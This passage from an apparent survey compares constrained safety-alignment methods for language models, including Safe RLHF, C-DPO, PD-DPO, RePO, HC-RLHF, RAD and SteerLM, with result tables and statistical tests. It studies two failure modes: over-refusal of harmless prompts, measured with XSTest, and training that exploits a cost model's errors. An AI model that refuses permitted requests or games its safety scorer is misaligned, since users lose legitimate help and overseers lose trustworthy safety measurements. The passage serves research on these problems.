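| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall inside the measured interval, and in the other two cases the model was safer than predicted. At the three largest multipliers, the middle of the interval is 0.1 to 0.2 points below the prediction, so a developer with a strict requirement should aim for slightly more safety than they need. The same cost model produced both the predictions and the measurements, so the result shows that training reached the predicted score, but not that people would find the answers that much safer.

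The close match is also a little surprising. With β at 0.1, a one-point lead carries so much weight that the estimate for each prompt depends almost entirely on the best of its 128 stored answers. The exact formula would favour even better answers that are too rare to appear in such a sample. The trained network may have fallen short of the formula by about as much as the sample did. If so, the predictions could be less accurate with longer training or a different β.

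Huang and colleagues' error bound also gets weaker as the model moves away from the reference. It limits the shortfall in safety to a multiple of the safety model's typical error, measured on pairs of the reference model's answers. The multiple is 1.4 if training leaves the model unchanged and 7.8 if training moves all the probability to answers that made up 1% of the reference model's output. The safety model may be accurate on the stored answers but much less accurate on those the trained model writes.

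With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, MoCAN was the safest of the methods compared at any given level of helpfulness. The other methods included the first-round *Safe RLHF* model and DPO trained on helpfulness or safety labels alone.

PeCAN, the second algorithm, is for developers who have preference labels but no score models. It trains one DPO model on the helpfulness labels and another on the safety labels, and uses their implicit rewards as the two scores. A search over stored answers finds λ as before, and a third DPO run trains the final model. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the implicit rewards, which predicted people's choices less reliably than the separate score models. The lack of a separate safety model also makes it harder to check whether the final model meets its limit.

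Latham and Moharrami's 2026 method applies the same idea to several sources of preferences. It first fits a score to each population's comparisons. The formula gives the best model for any set of multipliers, so the method then updates only the multipliers, which makes it *dual-only*. Its solution is a distribution over answers, so a developer still has to train a network to match it.

### Correcting λ with new answers

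A λ calculated from the reference model's answers is right only if the trained network behaves like π_λ. Iterative methods sample from the trained model to check this, then adjust λ and retrain.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced C-DPO, a method of this kind. For each λ, it relabels the original pairs with the combined score and trains with DPO. It then samples answers from the trained model and changes λ in proportion to how far their average cost exceeds the limit. Every new λ requires another DPO run, though each run is ordinary supervised training.

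The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with a limit of zero on the average cost. They tested it on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, with five answers to each, and scored the answers with learned reward and cost models.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| *Safe RLHF*, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
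| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Pure preference optimisation gave the highest reward and the highest cost. C-DPO with λ at 0.4 kept more than two-thirds of that reward, and its average cost of −0.58 just met the limit. But the costs had a spread of 16.7 points around that average, so nearly half of the answers probably still had a cost above zero.

Liu and colleagues conclude that C-DPO achieves much higher reward than *Safe RLHF* under the same constraint. But the two models had very different average costs, so the C-DPO model with λ = 1 is a fairer comparison. Its reward was 2.5 points higher than the *Safe RLHF* model's, and its cost was 2.2 points higher. The *Safe RLHF* model was also trained from a different starting model, Alpaca-7B, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

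Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, combined the two approaches. Their method, CAID, starts with the λ from the one-shot calculation. It then alternates between one pass of DPO through the data and an update to λ based on 64 new answers to each of 600 prompts. They compared CAID with one-shot training on the Alpaca-7B reproduction, giving both methods the same number of passes.

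The required safety gains ranged from 3 to 9 points. CAID's gains were close to the required ones, while the one-shot models tended to fall short of the smaller requirements and overshoot the larger ones. CAID also gave more helpful answers at the same level of safety. However, comparing the methods at an equal number of passes leaves out some of CAID's computation, because the model must write 38,400 answers for each update to λ.

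The one-shot calculation overestimates λ when it uses fewer than about 100 answers per prompt. If it also used 64 answers per prompt here, the overestimate could explain the overshoot at large margins but not the shortfall at small ones. The shortfall suggests that the trained networks also differed from the formula.

Zhang and colleagues prove bounds for both methods in terms of the *parametrisation gap*, which measures how closely the network can approximate any chosen distribution. The bound on the constraint error grows with the square root of this gap. For similar multipliers, the bound is tighter for one-shot training than for repeated updates. The theory therefore doesn't explain CAID's advantage, which more likely comes from correcting practical errors, such as a poor estimate of λ or incomplete training.

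A second experiment used a LLaMA2-7B model and maximised helpfulness while constraining harmlessness and humour, with 14 combinations of limits. Harmlessness and humour generally ended up close to their limits. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 points when each constraint required a gain of 0.20, but fell by 0.02 when each required a gain of 1.00.

### Reward first, safety second

The closed-form solution can also be reached in two stages. Let π_r be the best model for the reward alone, with the same KL penalty. Then

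$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \ \propto\ \pi_r(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda\, C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In the earlier three-answer example, training on the reward alone gave the harmful answer a probability of 0.80. Multiplying this by e^(−2.77) and rescaling all three probabilities to sum to 1 brings it to 0.20, the same probability that optimising reward and cost together gives.

Wachi, Tran and colleagues built SACPO (2024) on this relation. It first trains for helpfulness, then applies DPO to the safety labels, with the helpful model as the new reference model and β/λ as the strength of the KL penalty. With *y*₊ as the more harmful answer and *y*₋ as the safer one, the second loss is

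$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_- \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_+ \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

SACPO needs neither a reward model nor a cost model, and a developer who already has a helpful model can skip the first stage. But it offers no way to find λ. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* points out that SACPO's guarantee depends on how far the chosen λ is from the right one, and that this distance has no upper bound.

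That paper's own method, PD-DPO, also begins with a helpful DPO model. It rearranges the closed-form solution to express the cost in terms of the reward and the trained model, then substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry model for harm. The original reference model appears four times in the resulting loss, but those terms cancel, leaving exactly the SACPO loss above. This is also the MODPO loss, with harm as the labelled preference and the helpful model's implicit reward as the auxiliary score.

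The researchers tested PD-DPO at fixed multipliers of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and report that it outperformed SACPO. The SACPO model had a β of 0.1 and a β/λ of 0.025, so its λ was 4, the same as PD-DPO's highest multiplier. The two losses are identical at that value, so any difference there must come from the training settings. For example, PD-DPO had a 50% higher learning rate and smaller batches. PD-DPO did about as well as P-SACPO, a variant that merges the parameters of two models to adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety.

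The third-round *Safe RLHF* model still did better than PD-DPO on the Safe RLHF project's test set. It needed eight 80 GB GPUs, whereas PD-DPO ran on one with 96 GB, so a developer with limited hardware might accept PD-DPO's weaker result. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, PD-DPO scored higher than all the other methods.

One result suggests that the first stage contributes little to helpfulness. With λ at 3, the PD-DPO model scored 0.14 on helpfulness and 10.60 on harmlessness. When the researchers trained the helpful model on only 1% of the helpfulness labels, or about 270 pairs, the final helpfulness score fell by 0.83 to −0.69, and the harmlessness score rose to 12.12.

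PD-DPO's main addition to SACPO is a rule for updating λ. In the theoretical version, several people mark each sampled answer as safe or unsafe, and the method converts the share of unsafe marks into a cost using the same inversion that Liu, Kline and Wei apply to comparisons. If everyone agrees, the estimated cost is infinite, so in practice it needs a cap.

The researchers considered live human labels too expensive, so they used a published cost model. They started from the model with λ at 2 and trained it for 20 more steps while adjusting λ, which took less than an hour. They report a large improvement, but their scores are hard to reconcile with it. At their chosen cost limit of 1.495, a separate table lists scores of −9.96 for helpfulness and −3.05 for harmlessness. Both are far worse than the scores with λ fixed at 3, on the same test set and with the same scorers. Raising the limit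 by 0.005 increased helpfulness by 5.7 points, which suggests very noisy training or an error in the table. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for adjusting λ in this way.

PD-DPO's guarantee again covers only a randomly chosen checkpoint. Part of the error shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but another part depends on how well the preference data cover the answers that the trained and optimal models would write, and more rounds on the same data can't remove it. A proposed online version collects new comparisons during training and adds a bonus to the loss to encourage the model to write answers unlike those in the data. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the original coverage, but the bound grows with the number of possible prompts and answers, which is enormous for text. The experiments tested only the offline versions.

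### Limits on preference rates

The methods so far constrain a score, whereas *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) constrains how often people would prefer the model's answers. Its method, MOPO, maximises the probability that an answer beats a randomly chosen answer from the dataset on the primary objective, minus the usual KL penalty. The corresponding probability for each secondary objective must not fall below a limit. A limit of 0.5 for harmlessness means that the model's answers must be judged more harmless than the dataset's at least half the time. This is easier to understand than a limit on a learned score, but it is a weak constraint if most of the dataset's answers are harmful.

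MOPO also uses Lagrange multipliers. Let *p*(*y*) be an answer's probability of winning on the primary objective and *q_k*(*y*) its probability of winning on secondary objective *k*. For given multipliers, the method changes the reference model's probability for each answer by the ratio

$$\rho_\lambda(y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{p(y) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, q_k(y)}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

and raises λ_k when objective *k* falls below its limit. Nothing in this formula makes the new probabilities sum to 1. If every answer had a *p* of 0.5, β were 0.1 and the multipliers were zero, every ratio would be about 55, although the correct ratio is 1. The estimated rate on any secondary objective would be 55 times too high, so an implementation has to rescale the ratios before checking the limits.

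The rates come from a finite dataset, so a model that appears to meet a limit may break it in use. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore apply the limit to a pessimistic estimate. They reweight the stored answers to make the secondary objective look as bad as possible, while keeping the KL divergence between the new weights and the reference model below a small number ε. For small ε, this lowers the average by about √(2ε) times the standard deviation of the averaged quantity. With an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimate is about 0.51 when ε is 0.01 and 0.46 when ε is 0.05. If the limit is a minimum of 0.5, the model meets it only at the smaller ε.

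A larger ε gives more protection, but its value doesn't correspond to a stated level of confidence unless the developer ties it to the amount of data. The final step trains the model to imitate the stored answers, with more weight on those with higher ratios. Like UPO, MOPO can therefore only promote answers already in the dataset, and reweighting them can't reveal faults in answers outside it.

In a synthetic test with a known Pareto front, DPO missed large parts of it, whether it trained on one objective, on pairs where the two objectives agreed, or on a weighted combination. MOPO came close to the front. Agnihotri and colleagues also trained five language models with up to 8 billion parameters on assistant and summarisation tasks. They report that MOPO achieved consistently better trade-offs than the baselines, but they measured these with reward scores, so the results have the usual weakness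 of learned scorers.

### A limit on every answer

SafeDPO (2025), from Kim, Jang and colleagues, needs no multiplier because it aims to keep the cost of every answer, not just the average, at or below zero. The best model under this limit gives unsafe answers zero probability and ranks safe ones by reward. A safe answer must therefore beat an unsafe one in any comparison, so SafeDPO swaps the labels when the unsafe answer was preferred. It then trains a single model with a DPO loss. The approach assumes that the reference model can give at least one safe answer to every prompt.

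The limit on every answer holds for the ideal solution, but a network trained on finite data can still write unsafe answers. The swap also has no effect on pairs in which both answers are unsafe. It is the same for a slightly unsafe answer as for a very dangerous one, so the labels don't show how harmful an answer is. The method suits a developer who has reliable safe and unsafe marks and wants to forbid a category of answer, but not one who wants to set an average level of toxicity or readability.

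*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* found SafeDPO much weaker than PD-DPO. The researchers omitted a supervised training stage that SafeDPO normally includes, so that all methods would start from the same model, and they kept SafeDPO's original learning rate, which was one-thirtieth of PD-DPO's. Both choices are defensible, but together they may have made SafeDPO look worse than it is.

### When DPO reaches the constrained optimum

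Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues rely on the same theoretical result. If the labels follow the combined score, the dataset is large enough and the network can represent any distribution, the optimum of the DPO loss is π_λ. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO needs a further condition. For every pair, they require

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\,\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

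so the reference model must not favour the rejected answer too strongly. If it does, training can reduce the DPO loss while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one.

The problem Yang and colleagues describe is real, but it also affects reinforcement learning. Suppose the preferred answer has a reward 1 point higher, β is 1, and the reference model is 20 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one. The RLHF optimum is still about 7.4 times as likely to write the rejected answer, because the KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of labels favour the preferred answer, and the DPO loss on those labels is lowest at the same ratio. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also end up favouring the rejected answer, and call this the optimal trade-off. Their condition therefore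 determines whether the optimum ranks the pair as people do, and their claim that the two objectives differ whenever it fails is too strong.

The two methods give different results when data is limited. If the 73% majority appears in the dataset as a single label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more likely, rather than reaching a minimum at a lead of 1 point. Reinforcement learning with a reward model can still use the 1-point lead if the reward model has learned it from similar pairs.

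The condition also fails for many harmless pairs, because the probability of a whole answer falls with every token. If each token has a probability of about one half, an answer that is 150 tokens longer has a log probability about 104 lower. With β at 0.1, a reward lead of 1 point offsets only 10 of that difference. So the model may give a long, preferred answer a lower probability than a short, rejected one without having learned anything wrong.

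To fix this, Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a constraint requiring the trained model to rank each pair as people did. A variant called E-CPOC does this without a reward model, and the researchers report state-of-the-art results for CPO on standard benchmarks. The constraint applies to the order of the preferences and does not limit a secondary objective. It also moves the optimum away from π_λ, so a developer who combined it with MoCAN would have to re-estimate λ by sampling from the trained model.

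## Deciding what the limit promises and testing it

Most of the constraints described so far limit the average cost of a model's answers, so a model can meet the limit while giving only harmful answers to one group of prompts. Suppose the answers have a cost of −2 on 90% of prompts and +10 on the other 10%. The average is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8, which meets a limit of zero, although every answer in the smaller group exceeds it. Making the safe answers safer also allows the harmful ones to get worse without breaking the limit. If the cost in the larger group fell to −5, the cost in the smaller group could rise to 45 before the average reached zero.

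Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this *safety compensation*. They took a model whose average cost was already below zero, even though nearly half its answers were unsafe, and trained it further under a limit on average cost. The model kept producing many unsafe answers because the constraint added no pressure to reduce them.

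### A penalty on each unsafe answer

Rectified policy optimisation (RePO), the method that Peng and colleagues propose, aims to keep the cost of every answer at or below zero. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\, 0)\,\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Certifiable Safe RLHF also uses a maximum, but applies it to the average cost. That average is −0.8 in the example, so the penalty is zero. RePO takes the maximum for each answer before averaging. The safe answers count as zero and the harmful ones count in full, so the average is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

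The training loop resembles that of *Safe RLHF*, except that the trainer sorts each batch into safe and unsafe answers. The update uses only the reward advantage for safe answers and the combined advantage, $(A_r - \lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$, for unsafe ones. Then λ rises in proportion to the batch's average penalty. Since that average is never negative, λ never falls, and the researchers cap it to keep training under control.

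With any cap, the guarantee is only approximate. In the earlier three-answer example, a cap of 5 would leave the harmful answer with a probability of 3%. RePO also depends heavily on the cost model being accurate near zero, because an answer with a cost of −0.1 avoids the penalty as completely as one with −10.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with *Safe RLHF* and SACPO on two starting models. They used a published cost model from the Safe RLHF project to calculate the costs used in training, as well as the average costs and the first safety column below. GPT-4 judged safety on a mostly different set of prompts.

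| Model | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe by training cost model (%) | Safe by GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | – | 6.24 | 44.0 | 23.7 |
| with *Safe RLHF* | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6 | 51.2 |
| with SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7 | 59.5 |
| with RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, supervised | – | 7.51 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| with *Safe RLHF* | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
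| with SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7 | 25.0 |
| with RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

The Llama model trained with *Safe RLHF* had an average cost almost 7 points below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe, so a low average doesn't guarantee that few answers are unsafe. RePO did much better, but its average cost was also much lower, so the Llama comparison doesn't show that the per-answer penalty made the difference. The Alpaca comparison is better evidence, because the average costs differ by only 1.35 points and RePO still had fewer than half as many unsafe answers (3.9% against 9.4%).

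RePO lost no reward compared with the starting models. However, Peng and colleagues did not include a model trained on the reward alone, so the table can't show how much more reward the models would have gained without the penalty.

### A limit that holds with stated confidence

A developer only ever sees a sample of a model's answers, and a sample average below the limit may be luck. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deals with this by setting some prompts aside before training. The trained model answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the *m* answers, and a standard formula turns their average $\bar C$ and standard deviation *s* into an upper bound:

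$$U = \bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The factor *t* depends on δ, the accepted chance of error. For large samples it is about 1.645 when δ is 5% and 1.28 when δ is 10%. If *U* is at or below the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". By the theorem, the chance of returning a model whose true average cost is over the limit is at most δ.

The C-DPO model from the previous section had an average cost of −0.58, just under its limit of zero, with a spread of 16.7. If those figures came from one answer to each of 2,000 prompts, *U* would be 0.03 at a δ of 5%, and the model would fail. With the same figures from 4,000 prompts, *U* would be −0.15 and it would pass.

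To make a pass likely, HC-RLHF trains under a stricter constraint, $\bar C + K s \le \tau$, where

$$K = 4\,\frac{t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_m}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here *B* is the batch size, and $t_B$ and $t_m$ are the values of *t* for samples of size *B* and *m*. The researchers chose the multiples 4 and 2 by experiment, and use them to inflate the bound because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same data, and some will look safe by chance. With a batch of 64, 4,000 held-out prompts and a δ of 10%, *K* is about 0.69.

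In the example with two groups of prompts, where *s* is 3.6, the training constraint gives −0.8 + 0.69 × 3.6 = 1.7, well over the limit of zero. But the safety test gives only −0.73, so the same model would pass if it reached the test. The guarantee covers the average with high confidence but does not prevent safety compensation. Any protection for the smaller group comes from the training constraint, which penalises variation. Unusually safe answers also add to the variation, so at this value of *K*, making an answer more harmful would lower the constraint value if the answer's cost were more than about 1.45 standard deviations below the average.

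The researchers found no loss of helpfulness compared with *Safe RLHF*. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the HC-RLHF version of a Llama model on helpfulness in 55 cases and the *Safe RLHF* version in 30. On harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29. They also trained with each method at five limits from 0 to −12. On a large held-out dataset, HC-RLHF met all five limits, while *Safe RLHF* missed the two strictest. They ran each setting only once.

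A more basic problem is that the researchers trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that give zero a meaning in *Safe RLHF*. An average cost below zero, even if established with high confidence, therefore has no fixed relation to what people would call safe.

### A condition on the whole cost distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Its method, RAD, compares them by *quantile*. The 0.9 quantile, *Q*(0.9), is the cost that 90% of answers do not exceed. If the trained model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at every quantile, the reference model's costs have *first-order stochastic dominance* over the trained model's. This is a strong promise, but like the safety margin in MoCAN, it is relative to the reference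 model. It also pools all prompts, so answers to one prompt may get worse if answers to another improve enough.

Full dominance is hard to train for, so RAD uses a looser condition:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q),\ 0\big)\, dq \ \ge\ \kappa$$

The weights *w*(*q*) set how much each quantile counts, and κ is the required improvement. A developer can weight all quantiles equally or count only the worst tenth. The average cost of the worst tenth is called the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). In the example with two groups, the CVaR is 10, although the average cost overall is −0.8.

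This condition adds up only the improvements, so deterioration doesn't count against a model. Suppose every answer from the reference model has a cost of 0, and κ is 10. A trained model with a cost of −12 on 90% of answers and +50 on the rest scores 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 with equal weights, and passes. Its average cost is only −5.8, so it would fail an ordinary limit of −10 on the average. Any model that lowers the average cost by κ meets the equal-weight condition, so that condition is weaker than an average limit. If only the worst tenth of answers counts, this model scores 0 and fails. Chittepu and colleagues expect the deterioration to approach zero by the end of training, and a developer can check this by computing the same integral with the two models swapped.

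The trainer samples two answers per prompt, scores them, and finds the quantiles of their costs. For each quantile, it calculates how much the left-hand side would grow if that quantile fell slightly. Each answer receives its reward plus a bonus, scaled by λ, for every quantile at or above its own cost, so very harmful answers receive few bonuses. Without smoothing, the formula gives no bonus at quantiles where the trained model is already worse than the reference, which is where a correction matters most. RAD smooths the calculation with a technique from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest transport cost. The smoothing also provides usable gradients.

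The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with seven weightings, three times each, and with *Safe RLHF* for comparison. The cost model rated 55% of the starting model's answers and 93% of the *Safe RLHF* model's answers as safe. GPT-4o-mini then compared the models' answers to the adversarial prompts of HarmBench, a benchmark that had no part in training. These are the results for five of the weightings:

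| RAD weighting | Safe by cost model (%) | Reward compared with *Safe RLHF* | Less harmful than *Safe RLHF* on HarmBench: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92 ± 5 | Similar | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8 |
| Linear | 94 ± 3 | Lower | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9 |
| Power | 96 ± 1 | Similar | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7 |
| Exponential | 96 ± 1 | Similar | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9 |
| Worst tenth (CVaR) | 97 ± 0 | Lower | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9 |

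The CVaR version had the highest share of safe answers even though its average cost was higher than that of *Safe RLHF*, so controlling the average and controlling the worst cases gave different results. This safety came at the expense of helpfulness. The power and exponential versions, which also give more weight to high costs but do not ignore the rest, kept about the same reward as *Safe RLHF* and look like the better trade-off.

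RAD and *Safe RLHF* used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, so the equal-weight version of RAD is the fairer baseline for the other weightings. The other four weightings in the table have a higher share of safe answers, but the equal-weight version's results varied a lot between runs. On HarmBench, the CVaR version leads *Safe RLHF* by 3.7 points, but its wins and losses each have a spread of 7 or 8 points between runs. The power version's lead of almost 10 points is more convincing.

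### When no model can meet the limit

Suppose the limit on average cost is zero, but the safest answers a model can write have an average cost of 0.1. The dual function then slopes downwards at every λ, so λ rises throughout training. In the *Safe RLHF* update, the combined advantage approaches $-A_c$, and training stops taking helpfulness into account. With RePO, λ stops at its cap, and the developer gets a model that breaks the limit, with no warning.

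HC-RLHF at least reports the failure by returning "No Solution Found", but that result can also mean that the held-out set was too small. This outcome counts as safe in the proof because no new model is released. A developer who then goes back to the starting model may be using a more harmful model than the rejected candidate.

A limit that some model can only just meet may also be out of reach. For a network with a fixed number of parameters, Zhang and colleagues assume that some setting of the parameters beats the limit by more than *Mν*, where *M* is the largest possible score and *ν* is the parametrisation gap. With scores up to 20 and a gap of 0.05, that margin is more than 1 point. Before training, a developer can sample a few dozen answers per prompt, keep the one with the lowest cost for each prompt, and average those costs. If even that average is over the limit, the developer probably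 needs a looser limit or a safer starting model.

### Testing on fresh prompts

The final test needs prompts that had no influence on the language model, the cost model or the choice of checkpoint. The developer should split the data by prompt rather than by answer, because two answers to the same prompt often share a fault.

When the promise is a maximum rate of violations, the test can simply count them. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

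$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With no violations in *n* answers, the bound is approximately 3/*n*. For 300 answers, it is 0.99%, and a single violation raises it to about 1.6%. To support the claim "no more than one harmful answer in a thousand", a developer needs 2,995 answers without a violation.

These numbers assume independent samples. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts may be little more informative than 30 independent samples, for which finding no violations gives an upper bound of only 9.5% on the violation rate. The same arithmetic applies to the main experimental check of HC-RLHF's guarantee. The whole procedure ran 30 times with δ at 10% and never returned a model that broke the limit. The upper bound on its failure rate is therefore 9.5%, barely under the 10% that the theorem allows. This bound is itself optimistic, because the 30 training sets were overlapping resamples of the same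 data.

Testing several checkpoints and releasing one that passes also weakens the result. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true violation rate of 1%, and each is tested on its own set of 300 prompts. Each has about a 5% chance of showing no violations, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The developer can choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and test it on another, or require more violation-free answers from each checkpoint. For 20 checkpoints, requiring about 600 each would bring the chance that any passes back to about 5%.

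### Errors in the cost model

The bound is only as reliable as the judge that counts the violations, because it leaves out any harmful answers the judge passes as safe. Pandit and colleagues tested two cost models, their own and that of *Safe RLHF*, on answers from two language models. Of the answers the cost models passed as safe, people judged between 6% and 9% to be unsafe. At an error rate of 6%, all 300 answers in a test could pass, giving the bound of 1%, even though about 18 of them were harmful.

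Training can make this worse, because it favours answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. A sign of this is that safety improves much faster according to the training cost model than according to an outside judge. In the RePO experiment on Alpaca-7B, the share of unsafe answers fell from 56% to 4% according to the training cost model, but only from 76% to 28% according to GPT-4. Exploitation of the cost model's errors would produce this pattern, but the two judges mostly rated different prompts, so harder prompts could explain some of the gap. Peng and colleagues could separate the two effects by having both judges score the same answers.

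Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, used the same 1,024 prompts for both judges, which were a separate published cost model and GPT-4o-mini. Their method samples several answers and keeps the one with the best combined score, *r* − λ*C*. With λ at 0, the chosen answers were very harmful by the cost model's scores. Raising λ reduced the harm on that measure, but GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings hardly changed.

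The researchers attribute the flat ratings to the judge. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the published reward and cost models, so it seems to have rated overall quality both times. That is plausible, and it means an outside judge isn't automatically better. But the ratings would also be flat if the lower costs did not reflect safer answers. Human labels on a few hundred of the answers would help decide between these explanations.

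### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also meet a limit on harm by refusing too much. XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts, checks for this by mixing harmful requests with harmless ones that contain alarming words. Pandit and colleagues used it to test the *Safe RLHF* language model. By human judgement, the model correctly answered 221 harmless requests and correctly refused 179 harmful ones, which is 89% of the benchmark. The *Safe RLHF* cost model put these counts at 18 and 14. It penalised refusals, including one that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

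A cost model with this fault could teach a language model to avoid sensitive topics altogether. Judging by the human counts, this had probably not happened on a large scale, but the experiment is still evidence of errors in the cost model. The cost model's figures also need checking. On another set of prompts, Pandit and colleagues report that it rated only 9% of the *Safe RLHF* model's answers as safe, whereas Peng and colleagues report 91% for a cost model and a language model from the same project. Different prompts probably do not explain the whole gap, and the two teams may have scaled the scores or set the threshold differently.

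To detect over-refusal, a developer can keep a fixed set of harmless requests that sound dangerous and count how many the model refuses before and after training. If refusals rise as the average harm score falls, some of the apparent gain in safety comes from refusing requests that the model should have answered.

### A different mix of prompts

An average limit can also fail if the users change while the language model stays the same. In the example with two groups, the average cost is −0.8 when risky prompts make up 10% of the total. It rises to zero at one sixth and to +0.4 at 20%. HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that the mix of prompts never changes, and the HC-RLHF paper warns that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

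A model's measured safety can depend heavily on the test prompts. In the adversarial test by Pandit and colleagues described earlier, the team's cost model rated most of the *Safe RLHF* model's answers unsafe, but on 500 ordinary prompts the answers clustered in the safe and helpful range.

A separate limit for each group of prompts removes the dependence on the mix, as long as the groups themselves stay the same. Each group then needs its own test. A random sample of 300 prompts contains only about 30 from a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and finding no violations in those 30 still leaves a violation rate of up to 9.5% possible. To lower that bound to 1%, the developer has to test 300 prompts from the group and find no violations.

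## Training a model to follow control inputs

A constrained model's limit is set during training, so a school that wanted one reading level for ten-year-olds and another for sixteen-year-olds would have to train two models. One model with a control input can serve both groups, because its training covers many reading levels, with the level written next to each prompt.

CTRL, a 2019 language model by Nitish Keskar and colleagues, is an early example. It used control codes, which are tokens at the start of a text that specify what kind of text the model should write. Later methods replaced the codes with scores for properties such as helpfulness or complexity.

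### SteerLM

SteerLM, which Yi Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither comparisons nor reinforcement learning. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, used a slightly simplified version:

1. Predict. People rate answers on several attributes, and a model learns to predict those ratings.
2. Label. This model scores every answer in a larger set of conversations.
3. Fine-tune. The language model learns to imitate each answer *y*, given the prompt *x* and the answer's scores *a*. The loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, a)$.
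4. Request. When the model is in use, the developer writes the desired scores next to the prompt.

The original method also samples new answers from the trained model and fine-tunes on them, but HelpSteer omits this step because it brought little improvement.

SteerLM can also make use of bad answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on a rambling answer would teach the model to copy it, whereas SteerLM teaches the model to associate it with low coherence. The developer then asks for high coherence when using the trained model.

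For the first step, about 200 annotators rated each of 37,120 answers on its own, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The resulting version of Llama 2 70B scored 7.54 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10. Fine-tuning on the same answers without the scores gave 6.29, and RLHF on a public preference dataset gave 7.21 with five times the compute. Twelve volunteers who ranked answers without knowing their source preferred SteerLM to the RLHF model 62.9% of the time.

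Much of this lead comes from the new ratings. When Wang and colleagues left out the five HelpSteer attributes and kept only the cruder ones that came with the public conversations, the score fell to 6.90, below the 6.98 that DPO reached on the same conversations. The experiment is therefore better evidence for detailed ratings than for replacing preference learning with control inputs.

The team also measured how much the control inputs changed the model's answers. Turning up verbosity lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters. Turning up complexity raised the average reading level only from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1. Even at the simplest setting, a ten-year-old would struggle with the answers, although the annotation guidelines describe a simple answer as one that children can understand.

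### Why a model can ignore the request

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) states that SteerLM never explicitly enforces the requested attributes. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce recorded answers, but it never checks whether the scores of the model's own answers match the request.

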